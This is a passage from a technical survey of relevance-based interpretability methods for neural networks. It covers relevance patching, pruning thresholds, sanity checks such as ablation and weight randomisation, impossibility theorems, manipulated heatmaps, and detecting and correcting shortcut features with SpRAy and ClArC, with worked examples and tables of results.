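Activation patching, which swaps in a component's activation from a contrasting input, requires a new run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

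$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^\top \rho_n$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's list of activations for input $x$, and $\rho_n$ is its relevance per unit of activation. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, as does attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name-choosing task. The table gives the correlations for four of their eight models.

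| Model | Feed-forward outputs, gradient | Feed-forward outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons when the residual stream is included. The weakest results came from the largest model, Qwen2-7B, so the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not carry over to larger networks. All the figures come from sentences built from three templates, and they are for whole blocks at each token, not for single neurons or the edges between them.

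RelP is the LRP-derived score that did well in the verb-form experiments described earlier. In that work, Arora and colleagues applied it to single neurons and were the first to use it for the edges between them. Unlike the comparison in the table, their version treats attention weights as constants, so, like the attribution graphs, it misses any influence that passes through those weights. But it does not need a transcoder, so it avoids the errors that come from replacing part of the model.

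### The cost of edges and the effect of thresholds

One backward pass scores every unit in every layer, but it returns only the sums of the messages. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that the obvious way to recover the edges is to run a separate backward pass for each upper unit, with that unit as the target. Between two VGG-16 layers of 512 channels, this takes 512 passes to recover 262,144 edges. Following only the two most relevant channels at each step, as in the bee-eater graph, takes a few passes.

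Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to build graphs to explain why a language model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. They studied mistakes on realistic tasks, including one set with prompts averaging 12,374 tokens. They processed many targets in each backward pass, skipped targets with little relevance, and treated all the activations of one token at one layer as a single node. The graphs were informative for only some mistakes. The method also requires a single token whose replacement would have corrected the mistake, and they found a suitable one for only 17% to 41% of the mistakes, depending on the task.

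Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, so every published picture omits most of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph for one prompt at four pruning thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from what is left in the pruned graph.

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
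| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can read the 27-node graph in a few minutes, but it is also the least complete.

Thresholds on single units are especially likely to remove evidence that is spread across many units. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only neurons that contribute at least 0.5% of the total being explained, which is the sum of the five highest logits. This would remove a hundred neurons that contribute 0.4% each, even though together they contribute 40%. ADAG then automatically groups the remaining neurons by the input words they depend on and the outputs they affect, which makes the graph easier to read but cannot restore the removed neurons.

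A threshold on node relevance can also delete a unit whose large positive and negative edges cancel. In the three-unit network, a threshold of 2 would delete $x_2$, which has a relevance of only −1, even though its edges of 4 and −6 are the largest in the graph. It is safer to apply the threshold to the edges, or to the sum of their absolute values at each node, and to report the relevance of the omitted part.

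### Why one graph is not a wiring diagram

A wiring diagram would show every connection in the classifier, including those that a particular input does not use. A relevance graph depends on the activations as well as the weights. These are the edges of the three-unit network for two inputs:

| Edge | Input $(1, 2)$ | Input $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 2 | 4 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 4 | 2 |
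| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | −2 | −4 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ to $h_3$ | 3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ to $h_3$ | −6 | 0 |
| Sum (the logit) | 2 | 2.5 |

The weights are the same, but the strongest edge in the first graph is missing from the second because $h_3$ is inactive. Its inactivity still matters because an activation of 1 would have lowered the second logit from 2.5 to −0.5, but the graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in a language model that has features for declining to answer. Familiar names suppress these features, so a graph of the answer leaves them out even though their suppression is part of the explanation. They found the suppressed features by comparing a familiar name with an invented one.

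The weights alone are not a good substitute. Ameisen and colleagues found that some strong weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on real text. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of them, but the result then depends on the texts used.

Graphs built from many examples of one task are also specific to that task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used integrated gradients to find small subnetworks of GPT-2 for pairs of tasks, and scored each on how well it preserved the model's behaviour. The subnetwork for choosing names scored 0.63 on its own task and 0.24 on another. The other task's subnetwork scored 0.60 on its own examples and −0.47 on the names. A subnetwork found from an equal mixture of examples scored 0.63 on both tasks, but a mixed graph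 doesn't show which connections belong to which task.

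## Testing the scores, and what they cannot show

Relevance graphs and lists of relevant channels depend on relevance scores, and different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There are no known correct scores to settle such disagreements, but a user can change the network and check whether the effects match the scores.

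### Ablating units in order of their scores

The simplest test ranks a layer's units by their relevance for a class, using one set of images. It then ablates the top 1, 2, 5 or 10 units on new images and records the class's logit. The test needs two controls. Ablating the same number of random units shows how much damage any ablation does, and ablating the most active units shows whether relevance is more informative than activation alone. It also helps to record the logits of other classes, because if they all fall, the units matter to the network in general and not just to this class.

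Passing the ablation test shows that the units near the top of the ranking have large effects. It doesn't show that the values are right, since scores of 5, 3 and 1 produce the same order of ablation as scores of 100, 2 and 1. It also doesn't test the negative scores, which the user can do by ablating the units with the most negative relevance and checking that the logit rises.

The result also depends on what replaces the activation. Suppose a channel's activation is always between 3 and 5, and the channel adds twice its activation to the logit. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 6 to 10 on every image, but the channel never accounts for a difference of more than 4 between two images, because its contribution is mostly constant, like a bias. In a deeper network, the layers above also never received a zero from this channel during training, so part of the change may come from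 an unfamiliar combination of activations.

| Replacement | What the change in the output measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of the whole activation | The channel may never be zero on real images |
| The channel's average | The effect of this image's departure from the average | The average may be unnatural too, such as 5 for a channel that is always 0 or 10 |
| The activation from another image | The effect of the difference between the two images in this channel | The rest of the layer still comes from the first image |

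If a ranking beats the controls with only one of these replacements, the evidence for it is weak.

Patch-flipping has the same problem at the input, because an image with missing patches is unlike the training images. Chormai and colleagues filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used patches from a blurred copy of the image and acknowledged that different replacements give different results. Chormai and colleagues also counted negative class scores as zero, so their test measures evidence for a class better than evidence against it.

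A method called ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from the data and trains a new network on what remains, so that the network isn't tested on unfamiliar images. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking in this test. But the new network can learn to use other evidence, so ROAR measures how much the removed pixels help predict the label, which may differ from how much the original network relied on them.

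Even a good patch-flipping result is only indirect evidence for hidden-layer scores, because different channels can respond to the same pixels.

### Ablating groups, and self-repair

Ablating one unit at a time misses redundant units, as in the earlier example of two units that detect the same feature. Self-repair is a related problem, in which a later part of the network makes up for the loss of an earlier one. Suppose the logit is $h_1 + h_2$, where $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2$ is a backup in a later layer:

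$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.9 - h_1)$$

| Units ablated | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LRP gives $h_1$ a relevance of 1, which is reasonable because $h_1$ supplied the whole logit. Yet ablating $h_1$ lowers the logit by only 0.1, so someone who treated ablation as the correct measure of relevance would reject a sensible score. With the redundant units, the ablation results matched misleading scores of zero.

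We can separate the two effects by ablating $h_1$ while holding $h_2$ at its original value of 0. The logit then falls by 1, which is $h_1$'s direct contribution. The fall of 0.1 is the net effect of ablating $h_1$ when its backup, $h_2$, can change in response.

Layer normalisation can cause self-repair without any backup unit. Suppose a layer divides two activations of 3 by their Euclidean length, 4.24, and the logit is 5 times the sum of the results, or 7.07. Ablating one activation also reduces the length to 3, so the logit falls only to 5. With the divisor fixed at 4.24, it would have fallen to 3.54.

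To detect redundancy and self-repair, the user has to ablate several units together. The user can ablate the top-ranked units to test whether the network can do without them, or ablate all the others to test whether the top-ranked units are enough. In the redundant pair, the network can do without either unit as long as it keeps the other.

Ablating every possible group of channels is impossible, since a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs alone. People therefore ablate groups in order of relevance, but an inactive backup has zero relevance, so it ranks late. Recomputing the scores after each ablation helps. Once $h_1$ is removed, the relevance of its backup $h_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, and $h_2$ is removed in the next round.

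Removing a larger group of units gives the layers above activations less like those they were trained on, and removing enough units will break any network. A fair control is to remove a random group of the same size and similar total activation. If removing the top-ranked group lowers the logit much more, its units matter together. But the result does not show how much of the effect to attribute to each one.

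### Randomising the weights

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different sanity check. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and checked whether the explanation changed. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what those layers learned.

For hidden-layer scores, it makes sense to randomise only the layers above the one of interest. This changes how the network uses the layer's activations but not the activations themselves. If the ranking of channels hardly changes, it probably reflects how strongly the channels activate more than how much they contribute to the output. Randomising the layers below would replace the features that the channels detect, so there would be no reason to compare their scores.

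Sixt and colleagues ran the check on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and several LRP rules produced nearly the same heatmaps before and after the later layers' trained weights were replaced. DeepLIFT's heatmaps changed, as they should. A simpler test is to keep the network unchanged and compare the heatmaps for different classes. The positive-only rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one, with a structural similarity very close to 1. For the methods that passed, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8.

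Binder and colleagues, several of whom invented LRP, objected to using the randomisation check to rank methods. They tested methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by covering the patches rated most relevant. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did better than gradient-based methods in these tests, but the randomisation check had ranked guided backpropagation below those methods. Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict.

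One problem with the randomisation test is that noise passes it. The usual measure of similarity depends on the covariance between two heatmaps, which is close to zero if one of them is random. A program that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result. A rank correlation between two lists of hidden-unit scores has the same weakness. Binder and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods do well on the test partly because their heatmaps are noisy.

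The other reason is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant, because the lower layers hardly respond to it and so pass little information about it to the upper layers. In ResNet-34, the logits before and after they randomised one layer were clearly correlated, since the skip connection carried the signal past that layer. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the more active group a positive total contribution. By their theorem, the chance that the less active group contributes more is only about 3%.

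Binder and colleagues accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but they reject the idea that a bigger change means a better explanation. The objection is convincing, but it does not justify the positive-only rule, which also failed when Sixt and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed only the class.

A 2026 experiment suggests that heatmaps can hide changes inside the network. *Playing the network backward* treats relevance as flowing along many paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how much the distribution over these paths changes. As soon as the researchers began randomising layers, this distribution moved close to that of a fully random network. Some heatmaps kept much of their structure even with every layer randomised. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the rank correlation with the original heatmap was 0.454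 for the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. This result only weakly supports hidden-unit scores, because a unit's score adds up all the paths that pass through it. Like a pixel's score, it can stay the same while the paths change.

### Testing on a mechanism that is already known

Researchers can also test the method on a network or task whose answer they know in advance. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, questions about them, and masks marking the objects each question refers to. In a 2022 evaluation, its creators found that the positive-only rule highlighted the right objects particularly well. They suggested that the failure Sixt and colleagues had found might be limited to very deep networks.

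Sixt and Landgraf (2022) repeated the experiment in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 heatmaps for correct answers with heatmaps for wrong answers to the same questions. The heatmaps hardly differed, so a user who asked why the network had not answered "sphere" would have seen the evidence for "cube". The heatmaps did change when the question changed.

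They traced the good benchmark result to the network's design. The network attaches a summary of the question to every pair of image positions and learns in training to match the two. Positions that match the question become more active, so a heatmap can find the right object without reflecting how the later layers reach an answer. The benchmark needed another control, such as a wrong answer or a heatmap based on activation alone.

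Another problem with masks is that they mark where the evidence should be, but the network may use evidence outside them. In the ViT-B/16 tests of *Playing the network backward*, the method with the best localisation score did worse than AttnLRP when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels, with an area under the curve of 7.48 against 6.43 (lower is better). Ignoring a relevant background improves a method's localisation score but worsens its pixel-removal score.

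Both measures test heatmaps, but a researcher can test hidden-layer scores directly by setting some of a network's weights by hand. If a strongly active unit has no outgoing connections, any score other than zero is an error. A unit with a single negative connection to the logit tests the sign, and a backup added on purpose shows how self-repair affects the score. Even when all the weights are known, scores of 0 and 0.5 can both be justified in the network with two redundant units. A method that passes these tests on a small hand-built network may still fail on a trained network with millions of weights.

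### Adding up correctly is not enough

The first theoretical objection is that relevance scores can satisfy conservation, meaning they add up to the logit, and still be wrong. Suppose a logit is $5a - 3b$ and both activations are 1. The natural division of the logit is 5 and −3, which add up to 2, but 10 and −8 also add up to 2, as do 1 and 1. Ablating the units would show that the last two divisions are wrong, because removing $a$ lowers the logit by 5.

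The 2015 paper on LRP made the same point. Defenders of conservation can reply that a wrong total is still a useful warning of absorbed relevance or a programming error, but a correct total only rules out those problems.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues also explained why the positive-only rule failed their tests. Each layer's rule is a matrix $Z_l^+$ that distributes relevance from the layer above, and none of its entries are negative. The relevance several layers down is a product of such matrices applied to the starting relevance:

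$$R_l = Z_{l+1}^+\, Z_{l+2}^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, R_n$$

Under fairly general conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same list of numbers. The starting relevance then affects only the overall size of the scores, and rescaling the heatmap removes that difference.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second unit there. The second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second.

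| Layers down | Scores for one class | Scores for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.57 and 0.43 | 0.57 and 0.43 |

To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random relevance lists and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. For most rules, including the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the similarity eventually rose above 0.99. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. The basic rule did not converge, because it is equivalent to gradient times activation and its matrices contain negative numbers. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, did not converge either.

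Scores in the upper hidden layers have passed through fewer of these matrices, so they are less affected and may avoid the problem completely. Composites that use the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 started to converge only when the propagation reached the convolutions. Below that point, a different class could change how much relevance each region of the image received, but not how that relevance was distributed within the region.

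This makes the channels' shares at any one position nearly independent of the class. A channel's total over the image can still differ between classes, because classes may depend on different regions. Those regional differences help less in ResNet-50, because its last convolutional layers have only 7 × 7 positions and a few convolutions are enough to mix most of them. A user can check any hidden layer by computing its scores for two unrelated classes. If the two lists are nearly proportional, the scores carry little information about either class.

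*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps differently, as showing what information from the input the network uses rather than assigning scores to the inputs. Comparing the heatmaps from successive layers can then help to locate an error. In a misclassified photograph of sunglasses, the typical features stayed prominent throughout, but the network also emphasised the legs of the glasses and a button. The positive-only rule may therefore be useful for following information through a network, although its output is not a division of the logit.

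### What the Taylor justification leaves open

Deep Taylor decomposition depends on a reference point, which Montavon and colleagues left as a free choice. For the logit $5a - 3b$, with both activations at 1, the reference point $(3, 5)$ is a valid root because $15 - 15 = 0$. The resulting relevances are

$$5 \times (1 - 3) = -10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -3 \times (1 - 5) = 12 .$$

The relevance scores sum to 2, the expansion is exact, and both reference activations are possible for a ReLU neuron. Yet the unit that supports the class gets negative relevance, and the unit that opposes it gets positive relevance.

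Sixt and Landgraf showed that the problem gets worse over several layers. If the reference points stay constant when the activations change slightly, the procedure reduces to multiplying the ordinary gradient by the distance from the reference point, and it has the same instability it was meant to avoid. If the reference points move with the activations, their movement adds a term to the relevance of the layer below, and one can justify any explanation by choosing that movement.

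They also tested whether the usual rules satisfy the theory's own conditions. For a ReLU network, the expansion is exact only if the reference point and the input lie in the same linear region, where the gradient is constant. In a small three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs, only 38.7% of the reference points for the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ had the same gradient as the input. Also, 13.9% of the reference points produced the same output as the original input, so they could not be used to explain that output.

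The network was untrained, so it shows only that the conditions can fail, not how often they fail in practice. The example with $(3, 5)$ also ignores the advice of Samek, Arras and colleagues to choose a nearby reference point. That advice rules out the most absurd results but still allows more than one rule. LRP is also older than the Taylor justification and does not need it. Any rule needs to be tested by ablation however it was derived, and one that passes is useful even if its derivation is weak.

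### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what a feature's score can show about how the output responds when that feature changes. Their main theorem covers methods whose scores satisfy completeness and a second condition. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions.

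Suppose a user tries to tell from the score which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as an output that rises with the feature or one that falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour correctly. For any sufficiently flexible class of models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score, because they also differ further away.

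The argument applies to a hidden layer because the network above it is itself a function of that layer's activations. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0, and compare two possible networks above it:

$$F_1(h) = h, \qquad F_2(h) = 4h - 6\max(0,\; h - 0.5)$$

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual activation, so integrated gradients gives the unit a score of 1 in each. Raising the activation to 1.1 increases the first output to 1.1 but lowers the second to 0.8. Gradient times activation, which reflects the effect of small changes, gives 1 and −2, and the signs match the direction of these changes. But it wrongly implies that removing the unit from the second network would raise the output by 2. Removal lowers the output by 1, which matches the integrated gradients score.

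The theorem doesn't apply to the last hidden layer of most classifiers, where the logit is a plain weighted sum and no pair of misleading models exists. It also doesn't directly cover LRP, which is designed to satisfy conservation instead of completeness, but this isn't evidence that LRP predicts behaviour any better.

A more general reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets, with ten trained networks for each. They took 20 examples, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.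 But the image features were single pixels, so the result may not apply to whole channels, which have much larger effects.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. A ranking then cannot be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. Averaging over many trained models makes the scores more stable but leaves correlated features tied. Hidden units are even harder to rank across models, because channel 94 in one training run does not correspond to channel 94 in the next. Claims that a kind of feature matters for a task therefore need evidence from several trained networks, even if the scores for each network are accurate.

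### Manipulated explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the user. In the attack on photographs of Tibetan terriers, described earlier, Chormai and colleagues also required the total relevance to stay about the same, so checking the classifier's answer or whether total relevance was conserved would not have revealed the attack.

Their analysis of a hidden layer suggests that the attack left the original evidence in place and added relevance that cancelled it out. The first PRCA direction largely kept the original explanation. In the rest of the layer, the positive relevance looked like the attacker's target, while much of the negative relevance looked like the original heatmap with its sign reversed.

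Earlier work cited by Chormai and colleagues traced this vulnerability to the curvature of the network's output. Where the output surface bends sharply, a tiny change to the input can alter the gradient a lot while barely affecting the output. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function while computing the explanation reduces the curvature and makes the attack harder, but the explanation then describes a slightly different network.

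The PRCA result is encouraging, but it comes from one class, one layer and one network. The attack also targeted the full heatmap rather than the part that passes through the PRCA direction. An attacker who knew about this defence could target that part instead, and the experiment did not test whether that would work. For now, a large difference between the full heatmap and the PRCA heatmap is a reason to inspect an image more closely, but a small difference does not prove that the image is safe.

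### Which claims a score supports

Suppose a channel that seems to detect fur receives 30% of the "dog" logit for a photograph. The score supports the claim that, under the chosen rule and reference point, this channel accounts for 30% of that logit for that photograph. If the channel also passes the ablation tests, it is reasonable to say that the classifier used it. People often want to claim more, and each further claim needs its own evidence:

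| Claim | Why the score is not enough | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The network needs this channel to recognise the dog | Other channels may replace it | Ablate it alone and together with others |
| A higher activation would raise the logit | The score may depend on a distant baseline | Set the activation to a range of values and record the logit |
| The channel detects fur | The score is the same whatever name the channel has | Check images with fur but no dog, and dogs without fur |
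| The channel matters for dogs in general | The score is for one photograph | Repeat the analysis on new images from other sources |

The second test follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues, who recommend evaluating the model many times to find out how it would behave under a specific change. This takes more computation than a backward pass, but testing twenty values for each of ten shortlisted channels requires only 200 runs of the layers above.

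Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effects. Ablation can show that a channel affects a classifier's output, but this is a fact about the classifier rather than about what it classifies. If a channel for ruler markings raises the "melanoma" logit in a skin cancer model, removing the ruler from the photograph may change the model's diagnosis without affecting whether the patient has melanoma.

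## Finding and removing shortcuts

A skin cancer model that relies on ruler markings can do well in testing, because test photographs usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same markings. Researchers often call such shortcuts Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. People need relevance scores for a whole data set to find a shortcut, since a single image may not contain it. They can then look for the units responsible and correct the network, although most corrections also affect valid features.

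### Clustering relevance over a data set

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the evidence behind the classifier's answer:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the most similar ones and look for clusters in the resulting graph.
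4. Inspect a few images from each well-separated cluster.

Step 3 uses spectral clustering. Let $S$ be the matrix of similarities between heatmaps and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S .$$

If the graph consists of $k$ unconnected groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. Real clusters have a few links between them, so the lowest $k$ eigenvalues are merely small and the next one is clearly larger. The position of this gap suggests how many kinds of evidence the classifier uses.

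Lapuschkin and colleagues first analysed an older type of image classifier that was not a neural network, using photographs of horses. They found four clusters. One showed horses with riders, another showed hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two showed a source tag in the corner, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label the car "horse". In a neural network, SpRAy revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane images.

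ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to inspect this way. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore ranked the classes by a score that compares the distance between a class's clusters with the spread within each cluster. They checked 103 classes by hand and found that a high score was a good sign of a shortcut, but some of the lowest-scoring classes had shortcuts too. SpRAy also missed a shortcut they had planted. For each handwritten digit, they trained a network on a dataset in which a fifth of that digit's images were coloured. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, but its heatmaps did not form separate clusters.

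### Clustering in hidden layers

Heatmaps are hard to compare when a feature changes position, since the same watermark produces different heatmaps in the left and right corners. Heatmaps also make it hard to separate features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. Clustering the relevances of a hidden layer can help with both problems, because summing each channel's relevance over positions removes the location, and different channels may respond to the overlapping features.

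Anders and colleagues repeated their analysis at several layers of VGG-16. For "laptop", the clusters were most distinct at the input, where one group showed the same computer-drawn laptop lid from the same angle. For "swimming trunks", they were most distinct at the fourth layer. The two clearest clusters at that layer contained valid examples, and only the third, which showed men's upper bodies, was a shortcut. Simple shortcuts tended to stand out in early layers and complex ones in deeper layers. Clustering more than one layer is therefore worthwhile, but a person still has to decide which clusters are shortcuts.

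DRSA separates a layer's relevance into several features, and the subspaces it finds can replace SpRAy's clusters. Chormai and colleagues divided a VGG-16 layer into four subspaces for the class "carton", and one of them responded to a watermark of Chinese characters. That subspace's relevance separated watermarked images from the others with a score of 0.909, against 0.842 for the best SpRAy cluster (0.5 is chance).

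Looking for unusual activations is a weaker approach. Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in a data set and tested a detector that flags outliers among a class's activations. It did no better than chance. When they instead added the patch to images of other things, such as frogs, and relabelled them as aeroplanes, the detector found every one. This is probably because an aeroplane with a patch still has all the usual features of an aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual for the class, whereas a relabelled frog's are.

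### A watermark channel with legitimate uses

Achtibat and colleagues traced one shortcut to individual channels. VGG-16 had correctly classified a photograph of a safe, but the heatmap was strongest in a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Channels 203 and 361 were the two most relevant in a late layer within this band. The images that activated them most suggested that they detect white strokes, and the images for which they were most relevant showed written characters.

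The researchers then set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The network's confidence showed that these channels helped it predict "safe" but were not decisive, so it must also have used other features of the safe. This test used one image, and the researchers report another example in which the network depended strongly on its shortcut.

They also searched for other classes in which channel 361 was highly relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks. CRP heatmaps, which show where a single channel's relevance comes from, confirmed that the channel responded to the text. The watermarks are faint enough for people to overlook, which may explain why so many remained in the data. But the channel's relevance fell on the animal's whiskers for "puma" and on the web for "spider web".

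Deleting channel 361 would therefore remove valid evidence for pumas and spider webs. It would also leave the shortcut partly intact, because channel 203 and several others respond to the same watermark. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes. The possible repairs differ in what they change and when:

| Repair | What it changes | When it applies | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
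| Projection | Activations along one direction | To every image | Optional |
| Conditional projection | The same | To images that meet a condition | None |
| Subtracting a subspace's relevance | The logit of one class | When the relevance is unusually high | None |
| Sensitivity penalty | The network's weights | During training | Required |
| Pruning | Units unused on clean images | Permanently | Optional |

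### Projecting out a direction

Anders and colleagues developed two repairs under the name class artifact compensation (ClArC). Both begin with a concept activation vector $v$, of length 1, that points from images without the shortcut towards images with it. The augmentative version trains the network further while adding this direction to the activations of randomly chosen images from every class, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The projective version needs no further training. It inserts a layer that replaces each list of activations $a$ with

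$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z),$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the shortcut. This moves every image to the same position along $v$ and leaves all directions at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two units, the first detecting a valid feature and the second a watermark, and the average clean image has activations of $(2, 1)$. The correct direction is $(0, 1)$. The table compares it with a slightly wrong estimate, $(0.6, 0.8)$:

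| Image | Original activations | Correct direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a watermark | (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (0.08, 2.44) |
| Clean, with a strong valid feature | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (3.92, −0.44) |

The correct direction removes the watermark and leaves the clean image unchanged. The wrong one leaves more than a third of the watermark's excess activation, nearly erases the valid feature from the first image, and weakens it in the second.

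Such errors are common. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, added artificial reflections to photographs of skin and compared the change in activations with the estimated direction. The best estimate, which used pairs of images identical except for the reflection, had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.8 in the example above. The similarity fell to 0.47 with ordinary images, and was 0.33 when the direction came from the weights of a linear classifier. The better estimates divided the covariance between the activations and the presence of the artefact by the variance of its presence. If the artefact is labelled only as present or absent, this is the difference between the average activations of images with and without it. All the images should come from one class, or the direction will also include features of the class.

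A direction that detects the shortcut well may not represent the shortcut itself. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trained concept vectors without any examples of the target concept. These vectors still recognised the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normally trained ones. Much of the accuracy came from things that accompany the concept. One vector for cars seemed to respond to vegetation and road surfaces.

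Anders and colleagues reported that projection did little damage. On unmodified ImageNet photographs, the average logits, scaled so that the largest is 1, changed by no more than 0.03. In the photographs for a skin cancer model, colourful band-aids appeared only next to harmless moles. Projection in a late layer reduced the band-aids' relevance and increased that of the moles, but in an earlier layer it sometimes reduced the moles' relevance too. The researchers also added the band-aid direction to the activations and showed that projection restored the original answers. They acknowledged that this is not sufficient evidence, because they removed the same direction they had added.

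### Correcting only under stated conditions

Bareeva and colleagues found much larger costs on the same collection of skin images, ISIC 2019, when they suppressed band-aids, skin markings and reflections together. Their remedy is to run the network once, check a condition, and repeat the upper layers with the projection only if the condition holds. One condition is that the predicted class is among those linked to the artefact. Another is that a separate detector finds the artefact in the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and on images with an added reflection:

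| Correction | ResNet18, clean | ResNet18, reflection | VGG16, clean | VGG16, reflection | EfficientNet, clean | EfficientNet, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 50.1 | 79.5 | 20.1 | 85.3 | 57.9 |
| Every image | 61.0 | 45.1 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| Linked classes only | 83.3 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 47.7 | 78.6 | 65.7 |
| Detected artefacts only | 83.0 | 46.2 | 79.2 | 27.6 | 83.5 | 59.8 |
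| Both conditions | 83.0 | 50.3 | 79.2 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 63.0 |

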